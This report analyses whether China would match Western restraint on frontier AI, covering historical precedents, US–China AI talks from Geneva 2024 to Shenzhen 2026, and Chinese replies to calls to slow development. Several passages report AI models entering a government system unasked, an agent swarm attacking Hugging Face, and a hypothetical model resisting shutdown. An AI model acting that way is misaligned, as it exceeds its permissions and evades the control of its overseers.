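Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences organised a summit on the subject with its American and British counterparts. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Many Western countries already banned the practice, and later that month Congress barred American regulators from considering applications for it. Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003 but set no criminal penalty.

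In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and the authorities stopped his work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

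The court that convicted He Jiankui had to use a law on medical practice because China had no specific crime of germline editing. The legislature created one in an amendment that took effect in March 2021. Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now go to prison for up to seven years. He Jiankui has returned to research since his release in 2022, but nobody is known to have repeated his experiment in China.

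This is not reciprocity under the definition used here, because Western countries had restrained themselves long before and China did not make its law depend on theirs. The case shows that China can move from a loose guideline to prison sentences in little more than two years when its own scientists share the norm and a scandal has embarrassed the state. China gave up very little by doing so, because germline editing offered no military advantage or large market, and Chinese scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory.

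### The conditions for restraint

Five conditions help explain these episodes, though their strength varies a lot between episodes. The table's satellite column covers China's informal restraint after 2007, because China never accepted the American pledge.

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Destroying satellites | Cyber theft | Germline editing | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
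| China had caught up | Enough for deterrence | Yes | No | No race to win | No, six to nine months behind |
| Outside pressure | Protests, Japanese aid | Protests | Threat of sanctions | Foreign criticism | Chip controls already in force |
| Reputation | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Mixed |
| Domestic interest | Modest | Protecting China's own satellites | Control of army hackers | Control of rogue scientists | Fear of losing control, against economic growth |
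| A way to check | Seismic stations | Tracking debris | Partial | Weak | Weak for training, better for releases |

Frontier AI fails the first condition for now. China's record suggests that Beijing would use a Western pause to catch up, as it used the American moratorium on nuclear tests. Whether it would then stop depends on whether it saw some level of AI capability as enough. In 1996 China could settle for a small arsenal because a few dozen warheads that survive an attack can deter a much larger power. A fast follower might likewise be satisfied with models good enough for its factories and cyber defences. A racer would not see any level as enough, because it expects the strongest model to beat all the others.

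Pressure worked best in 2015, when Washington made one specific demand and held back sanctions once China agreed. The chip controls are much harsher than those sanctions would have been, but Washington has already imposed them. China also depends much less on other countries than it did in the 1990s, so a partial suspension of Japanese aid would have little effect today.

Concern for its reputation may even discourage China from restraint in AI. In 1996 many developing countries wanted China to stop nuclear testing. Today Beijing is courting some of the same countries with open models and places on training courses, and they would probably see a Chinese slowdown as a loss. That could change after a serious accident, particularly one caused by a Chinese model. The He Jiankui case suggests that the state would then act quickly, at least against the developer.

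Domestic interest looks like the most promising condition for Chinese reciprocity. Xi had his own reasons to restrain the hackers, and the Party likewise has reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can control. But in the earlier cases, acting on domestic interest cost the economy very little, or even helped the leadership. Halting the country's best AI companies would be expensive, and Beijing has already loosened its AI rules once to help the economy.

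### Where the comparisons fail

Nuclear testing is the most encouraging precedent and probably the least similar to AI. The state owned the whole programme, so one decision could end it. A test is also a single, violent event, whereas private companies improve AI models continuously, on chips that also serve ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a ban harder to enforce each year.

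AI also moves faster than nuclear testing did. China took almost four years to follow the American testing moratorium. If Western AI companies had a six-month lead, a halt of about a year would probably let Chinese companies catch up, and by then a decision by Beijing to halt as well might come too late to prevent China from taking the lead.

Cyber theft is a closer match to AI development. Both are commercially valuable, easy to deny and spread among many groups that the state only partly controls, so it is discouraging that restraint on cyber theft was the first to break down. The most likely form of cheating is also similar. Hackers moved to quieter methods after 2015, and a Chinese laboratory or an American company could likewise keep its public releases within an agreed limit while training stronger models for internal use.

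Germline editing is weak evidence of how China would respond to a general AI slowdown, but it may be a fair guide to narrow prohibitions. Chinese and Western scientists have agreed that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Few Chinese companies would lose money by obeying a law against deliberately developing such systems. But a general-purpose model may acquire these abilities while its developer is pursuing something else, whereas embryo editing is always deliberate.

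Four cases are too few to show which conditions mattered most, and each took place under different leaders or at a different stage of China's rise. They are evidence against the claim that China never restrains itself when others do, but they give a Western government little reason to expect China to copy a unilateral pause quickly. The United States made two unilateral pledges, and China answered one after almost four years and voted against the other. The fastest formal commitment came in 2015, when Xi and Obama negotiated directly and Xi knew the consequences of refusing.

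## US–China government talks on AI, from Geneva 2024 to Shenzhen 2026

In 2024 the US and Chinese governments began a series of talks on AI, the nearest equivalent in this field to the bargaining between Xi and Obama over cyber theft. By early December 2026 the talks had produced one specific principle, about nuclear weapons, and an agreement that the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government had publicly offered to slow its own frontier development.

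### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation. China sent the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington.

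The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side announced any change to its own conduct, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

Two months after Geneva, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had resumed only the previous November. Beijing presumably thought Washington valued the talks more than China did, since breaking off talks puts pressure only on a side that values them. An AI arrangement that relies on regular meetings could stop just as suddenly the next time the United States sells weapons to Taiwan.

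On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons in almost the same words, so China clearly agreed to it.

The Lima statement required no new restraint from the United States. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, which is a broader promise.

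China gave up slightly more than the United States. It generally resists discussing its nuclear forces with Washington as long as the American arsenal is several times larger, and it had just broken off talks about them. Biden also had only two months left in office, so Beijing can't have expected much in return. But the Party keeps very tight control of its nuclear weapons, and there was no sign that it wanted a machine to decide when to use them. The statement includes no means of verification and doesn't affect how anyone trains a model, so it barely changes the odds that China would reciprocate.

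### Beijing and New York

The second Trump administration held no government talks on AI with China until 2026. When Trump visited Beijing that May, Bessent told an American television interviewer that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026).

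The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days after the visit, lists outcomes on Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He did not mention Bessent's protocol, which was also absent from the AI outcomes the two governments announced in September.

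The protocol would have been a demanding test of China, because a serious version would have raised the question of whether China should keep releasing its best models openly. Both governments want to keep terrorists away from powerful models. An American company can cut off a terrorist by closing their account, but that doesn't work once a company has published a model's weights.

The next talks took place in New York on 20 September, after Beijing published conditions for them. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in a day of trade talks with Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which records only that the two teams discussed it. Bessent, by contrast, concentrated on creating a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S.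 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats had represented China. Trade officials are better placed than diplomats to exchange looser chip controls for limits on AI. But holding the talks under the trade mechanism also ties AI safety to tariffs and farm exports, so a trade dispute could interrupt them, as the Taiwan arms sales interrupted the nuclear talks.

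### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he told Trump both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The White House published its list of outcomes late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

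| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

In the American text, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, whereas AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. The dialogue's name is therefore not evidence that the two governments are discussing such systems, though some news reports give that impression.

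The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The discrepancy is minor so far, but it is a reason to be cautious about American announcements of what both sides have agreed. The choice of words could matter more once the governments decide which incidents to report. A failure in an ordinary factory robot, for example, might count as an AI incident in Beijing but not as an SI incident in Washington.

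Both texts promise talks and warnings, but neither limits any model. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also recorded an agreement to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the AI dialogue (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

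### The incident channel

Bessent wanted a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. In mid-November, nearly two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what a government should do after an alert. Neither government appears to have published these details since. They may have settled some privately, but there is no public evidence yet that the channel works.

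In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If it had entered a similar system in China, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence, and a quick explanation would have been valuable.

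But Washington could give that explanation only if the company had noticed and reported the intrusion. China would have a further difficulty, because one of its open-weight models could cause an incident on a server in Brazil without anyone in China knowing.

When one government calls, the other also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), argues with good reason that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

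Agreeing to a hotline is weak evidence that a country is willing to slow down, since even a country racing to build AI wants to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

How Beijing uses the channel could be more informative. If China were racing, it would still report an accident that risked provoking American retaliation, but it would have little reason to report a lesser failure, such as a Chinese model that had tried to avoid shutdown in a laboratory. That report would embarrass the company and give Americans an argument for more restrictions. Volunteering such information would therefore be modest evidence that China was not racing.

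### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In television interviews, American officials later claimed two agreements on AI.

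BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The headline is stronger than the remark, because leaders who agree that some guardrails would be good without discussing what they are have not yet accepted any.

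Bessent made the second claim the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker because, once a person had approved an operation, it would let a drone choose its own targets, which the first would forbid.

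The official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), confirms neither claim. According to this account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI, and it attributes the phrase "super intelligence" to Trump alone.

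The omission does not amount to a denial, since Chinese accounts of such meetings are short and Beijing may not have wanted to publish a promise before officials had worked out its meaning. Bessent may also have taken Xi's general remark about human control, which repeats wording China has used since 2023, to be about military AI. Both governments recorded the nuclear principle in Lima. Until Beijing does the same for the wider military principle, the evidence supports only the claim that an American participant believes Xi agreed to it.

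If Xi did agree, even the weaker version would go beyond Lima by also covering conventional forces. It would also be a change for both countries, neither of which endorsed the military AI declaration at A Coruña in February. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, though their declaration contained no new arms control agreement (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The dialogue could eventually replace some of the talks China suspended in July 2024.

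It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But the governments had announced no separate date by 17 November, and neither appears to have published a record of a working session by early December. Officials may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue. If so, neither government has made public any testing protocol, incident threshold or limit on models that resulted from it.

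### Who held back

In Shenzhen, China sounded more willing to cooperate than the United States. Xi asked for coordination on safety. Trump told the APEC leaders he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

Xi risked little by making the request, because Trump was publicly rejecting international rules. The Chinese account also contains no specific proposal that Trump could have accepted.

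American officials put forward most of the year's concrete ideas. Bessent proposed the protocol in May, pushed for the incident channel in September and listed pre-release testing for November. But none of these would have limited how fast American companies develop frontier AI. In the November interview, he said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

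China's willingness to match binding American limits therefore remained untested. A test would require Washington to offer a limit on its own companies, such as compulsory testing before release or a cap on training, and ask Beijing to accept the same. Bessent never publicly made such an offer, so the talks he led provide no evidence for his prediction that China would refuse, although he may be right.

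### What the talks show about Chinese intentions

American officials and Chinese commentators each say the other country entered talks out of weakness. Bessent, as noted earlier, attributes China's interest to the American lead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

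The figures on chips and models support Bessent's claim about who is ahead, but they don't establish why either side is talking. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That motive would apply to a country that was ahead or behind, and Beijing presumably learns similar things about American AI. Both governments would then have reason to attend even if neither intended to slow down, so attendance alone is poor evidence of China's intentions.

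Chinese analysts tend to see the talks as the start of something more lasting. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contacts between officials and armed forces looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". In May, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, set a useful standard for judging this by asking whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. After the visit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects promising.

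By that standard, the talks had made little progress by December. The governments had agreed only on procedures, by naming a dialogue and announcing a channel. A staffed channel with agreed thresholds would be the first practical result. Even so, the talks have changed considerably since Biden's term, when the governments held a single AI meeting in Geneva. The two leaders themselves have since discussed AI repeatedly.

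Frequent meetings could strengthen the incentive to cooperate in the repeated game described earlier, because a government that expects to face the same counterpart in a month has more to lose from breaking a promise. Bessent said the leaders had never before met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). But this incentive depends heavily on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi, and an AI agreement would have to survive a change of president.

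American analysts are more doubtful. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded that the May summit left strategic competition unchanged and that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition. Her explanation fits the record better than any account in which one side wanted serious limits and the other blocked them.

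Kyle Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust might get in the way. China could agree to this without slowing its AI development, so acceptance would be weak evidence of reciprocity. A refusal would be stronger evidence that it would not reciprocate, because China would be giving up so little by agreeing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The American side could propose such an exchange there, or a written definition of a reportable incident, and see whether the same wording appears in both governments' accounts.

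## How China answered the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Between July and December 2026, employees and then chief executives of American AI companies publicly called for slower frontier development, and some of the companies delayed their own work. China's replies are the closest evidence so far to a direct test of whether it would reciprocate. Chinese diplomats had reportedly already suggested a pause a few months before these appeals.

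### The pause that Chinese diplomats floated

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (The Economist, 9 May 2026) reported that Chinese diplomats "have floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development". The magazine did not name the diplomats or say when and to whom they suggested it, and no official Chinese text proposing a pause appears to be public. The article mentioned the idea alongside a plan for the West to share AI technology with poor countries and China's wish for global standards that keep humans in control.

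Two Chinese experts had publicly said something similar in late April. At an event in the US Capitol, Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing safety institute, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, considers China's stated safety concerns a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". A country that is behind also gains when the leader pauses, so it might well suggest a pause even if it intends to keep racing. The article's account of the 2024 Geneva talks supports the sceptics. People familiar with those talks said the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls.

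Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, explains Chinese reluctance differently. Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have also made officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place. A government that thinks this way could sincerely want a pause and still refuse one that preserved an American lead.

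### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and more than 1,300 people had signed it by early September.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they left open how pacing would work. China therefore had nothing specific to accept or refuse, and the letter was not addressed to Beijing.

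Chinese officials were already arguing with Washington about distillation. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and American officials accused the company of distilling American models to build it. CSET introduces its translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* as the Chinese government's first direct response to that charge. Safety and commercial rivalry had become hard to separate well before any American executive asked China to cooperate on pacing AI development.

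### The television post

In its post from around 1 September, China Central Television addressed this problem by asking Washington to separate security threats from technological competition. Beijing would presumably count chip controls and most complaints about distillation as competition.

The broadcaster also attacked Anthropic and said Washington could show that its rules bind American companies first. It said Washington should investigate those companies, make more of their rules public and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks.

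The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition, and adds that Washington got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Washington also exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework for frontier AI, so Chinese models faced fewer restrictions in the American market than American ones did. But the administration kept the framework secret, and campaigners were suing to see it. Beijing had asked for proof that the rules applied to American companies, which it can't check while the framework is secret.

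The broadcaster also went beyond these conditions in its post, raising the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This was the closest any Chinese statement in these months came to proposing mutual limits. The suggestion concerned particular capabilities rather than the overall speed of development, so it fits a ban on, say, models that can carry out large cyberattacks unaided much better than it fits a pause.

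A country racing to lead in AI might also want joint testing, since it would learn something about American models, though it would have to expose its own. A bigger weakness is that a broadcaster's post does not commit the government, even if somebody senior approved it, and the word "possible" would have let Beijing stop at testing.

### Amodei's two requests

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking huge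 numbers of computers.

Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used the time to improve alignment. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

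This was much more moderate than a pause, and Amodei accepted that global pacing would require China's cooperation. But he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. According to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

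In the earlier catch-up formula, Amodei wanted to reduce the West's speed and use the controls to push China's lower still. Even a Beijing official willing to match a Western slowdown month for month would have had good reason to reject a plan that left China further behind.

### What the Chinese replies objected to

Asked about the essay on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said that all parties should work together on AI.

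In the quoted remarks, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. Faisal later wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, but the reported remarks do not include that accusation about motives. Some of Guo's answer was standard language. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had told reporters that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

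China's commerce ministry probably didn't reply to Amodei's essay. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof of America's pursuit of "technological hegemony". But very similar words appear in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), which the ministry issued on 9 September, three days before Amodei published, in response to an American security advisory about distillation. Stan seems to have misreported the ministry's comments on the advisory as comments on the essay. If so, only one Chinese ministry is known to have answered Amodei.

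The ministry's actual statement was less hostile than the phrase about hegemony suggests. It said that AI was at a critical stage, with "recurring risks", and that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States. It also promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

Global Times supplied most of the criticism. In an editorial on 13 September, the state-run newspaper said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It then published two reports with comments from Chinese experts, and People's Daily Online carried one of the reports.

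| Who replied | Main objection | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Fearmongering and confrontation damage AI governance | Tone |
| Global Times editorial | The essay is a plan to contain China | Controls |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator | Amodei seeks China's cooperation while trying to hold it back | Controls |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source rivals | Controls and motives |
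| Liu Shaoshan, Shenzhen AI institute | Companies become more valuable by making AI sound dangerous | Motives |
| Li Yong, trade researcher | Talk of runaway AI protects investors | Motives |
| Ma Jihua, telecoms expert | No company will really slow down | The slowdown |

Most of these objections concern the controls or the motives behind the essay. Ma came closest to objecting to a slowdown itself, but even he did not argue that slower progress would be bad. He told Qi that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". In the assurance game, that amounts to putting *p*, the probability of real Western restraint, close to zero. Companies could disprove this objection by slowing down, which makes it more useful than a complaint about motives.

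Beijing's failure to criticise the rest of the plan does not show that it accepted it, though. The controls are the easiest part for China to attack, so even a government intent on racing would concentrate on them. None of the replies proposed an exchange, such as a Chinese limit on training in return for access to chips.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem from Beijing's side. If Washington restricts China's access to computing power but wants it to cooperate on frontier safety, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei wanted both coordination and tighter controls, and his essay did not offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint.

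### What Western companies actually did

Ma soon turned out to be at least partly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training after the July incidents, and OpenAI paused again briefly in September. On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both published essays disclosing that their companies had slowed internal development. Altman said OpenAI had done so "at a real competitive cost".

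Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Faisal reports that this work included cleaning up training data and fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues. No accident forced the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

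Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposed that Congress require a much longer minimum wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But only Anthropic delayed. Its American competitors could keep training, so the delay set Anthropic back more than it set back the United States. The delay therefore gave Chinese officials only modest evidence that the West as a whole would slow down.

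In his new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident hotline with China but wanted coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", which are China's main objection. He again rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### Chinese companies in the same months

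The best candidate for reciprocal restraint is Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3, announced seventeen days after the July letter. But Z.ai said it delayed the release because of the model's hacking ability, and the timing alone is poor evidence that the American employees influenced the decision.

DeepSeek published its release policy on 3 December, three days after Amodei's and Altman's new essays. The policy probably wasn't a response to them, since a company would struggle to draft and approve one in three days, and DeepSeek had other likely reasons for it, including European law. Still, the policy shows that one of China's most ambitious companies was willing to set conditions on its strongest models while Chinese experts were publicly rejecting an American slowdown.

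Other Chinese developers kept releasing stronger models. Qi cited a JPMorgan analysis that found Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had "landed close to the US capability frontier". China had not promised to slow down, so neither release broke a promise. Western companies were also still releasing models, which Amodei's version of pacing allowed.

### The Hong Kong forum

The most detailed Chinese response came at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. The South China Morning Post reported the debate the next day, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays much of that report. The speakers were senior academics and advisers, and none spoke for the leadership, so Kanchwala's headline overstates their rank.

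Gao Wen, the adviser who called development "paramount", argued that regulators should not restrict AI progress as a whole because of any single worry. But he thought they could fairly restrict systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's main fear. An AI system that builds its own successor with little human help might well exceed its design limits, and it could give the successor different goals. Both men accept continued development in general, but Amodei wants every frontier developer to slow down, while Gao wants to restrict only systems with particular dangerous properties.

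Gao's phrase "beyond design limits" could cover nearly every frontier model, because large models often turn out to have abilities their developers did not plan. Read narrowly, it might cover almost none, because a company can say it designed its model to be general. American negotiators could learn a lot by asking Gao which existing systems he would restrict.

Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only after a system has changed its own goals could come too late. Regulators would have to slow development earlier, while still uncertain, or require tests that can detect the change before release. Xue did not draw that conclusion in the reported remarks, though it would fit with what he said in Washington in April.

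Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to the people asking for the slowdown. He argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He preferred to treat AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

Gong's comparison supports more delay than he may have intended. Aviation regulators do not let a new airliner carry passengers until it has passed its tests, and they can ground a whole fleet after a serious accident. A similar system for frontier AI would need a regulator with the power to stop a release. Such a system might not limit training, but it would go well beyond what Chinese law currently requires of frontier models. It resembles the testing and blocking powers in Amodei's November proposals.

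The panel also saw room for cooperation with the United States. Gong suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. So experts who publicly rejected the American appeal still wanted to work on some of the tools a mutual slowdown would need.

### How good a test was it?

The year 2026 was a poor test of whether China would match Western restraint, because for most of it there was little restraint to match. Companies' pauses were short and mostly meant to repair security problems. Anthropic revealed its six-week delay only on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), so by 5 December China had known about it for less than a week.

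The request also came from a company, while the American government was rejecting a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, citing Reuters, reported that Washington's idea before the September talks was to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. Even if Beijing had accepted Amodei's plan in full, he could not have promised that other American companies would slow down or that Trump would make them.

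Combining the request with tighter controls weakens China's refusal as evidence, and Bayes' rule can show roughly how much. Suppose a reciprocating China would reject a request like Amodei's with probability 0.9, because accepting would mean falling further behind, and a racing China would reject it with probability 0.98. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) The likelihood ratio is about 0.92, so a refusal lowers a 25% chance of reciprocity only to 23%. Now suppose Washington had offered equal limits on both sides and some relief from the controls. A reciprocating China might reject that offer with probability 0.4 and a racing China with probability 0.9. The ratio would then be about 0.44, and a refusal would lower the chance of reciprocity from 25% to 13%.

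Sceptics can still fairly argue that Beijing could have welcomed the idea of pacing while condemning the controls and challenging Trump to bind his own companies. Endorsing the idea would have carried little risk, because Trump was unlikely to accept the challenge, and it would have made China look responsible. A government eager for mutual restraint would probably have seen the opportunity.

Beijing did not renew the idea of a pause in September, which also counts against Fedasiuk's theory that China talks about safety mainly to embarrass the United States. China had an ideal occasion to do so that month, when the American president publicly dismissed the fears of his country's leading AI executives. More likely, officials saw no benefit in praising a plan meant to widen the American lead, or did not want to raise doubts about China's own companies and their open models.

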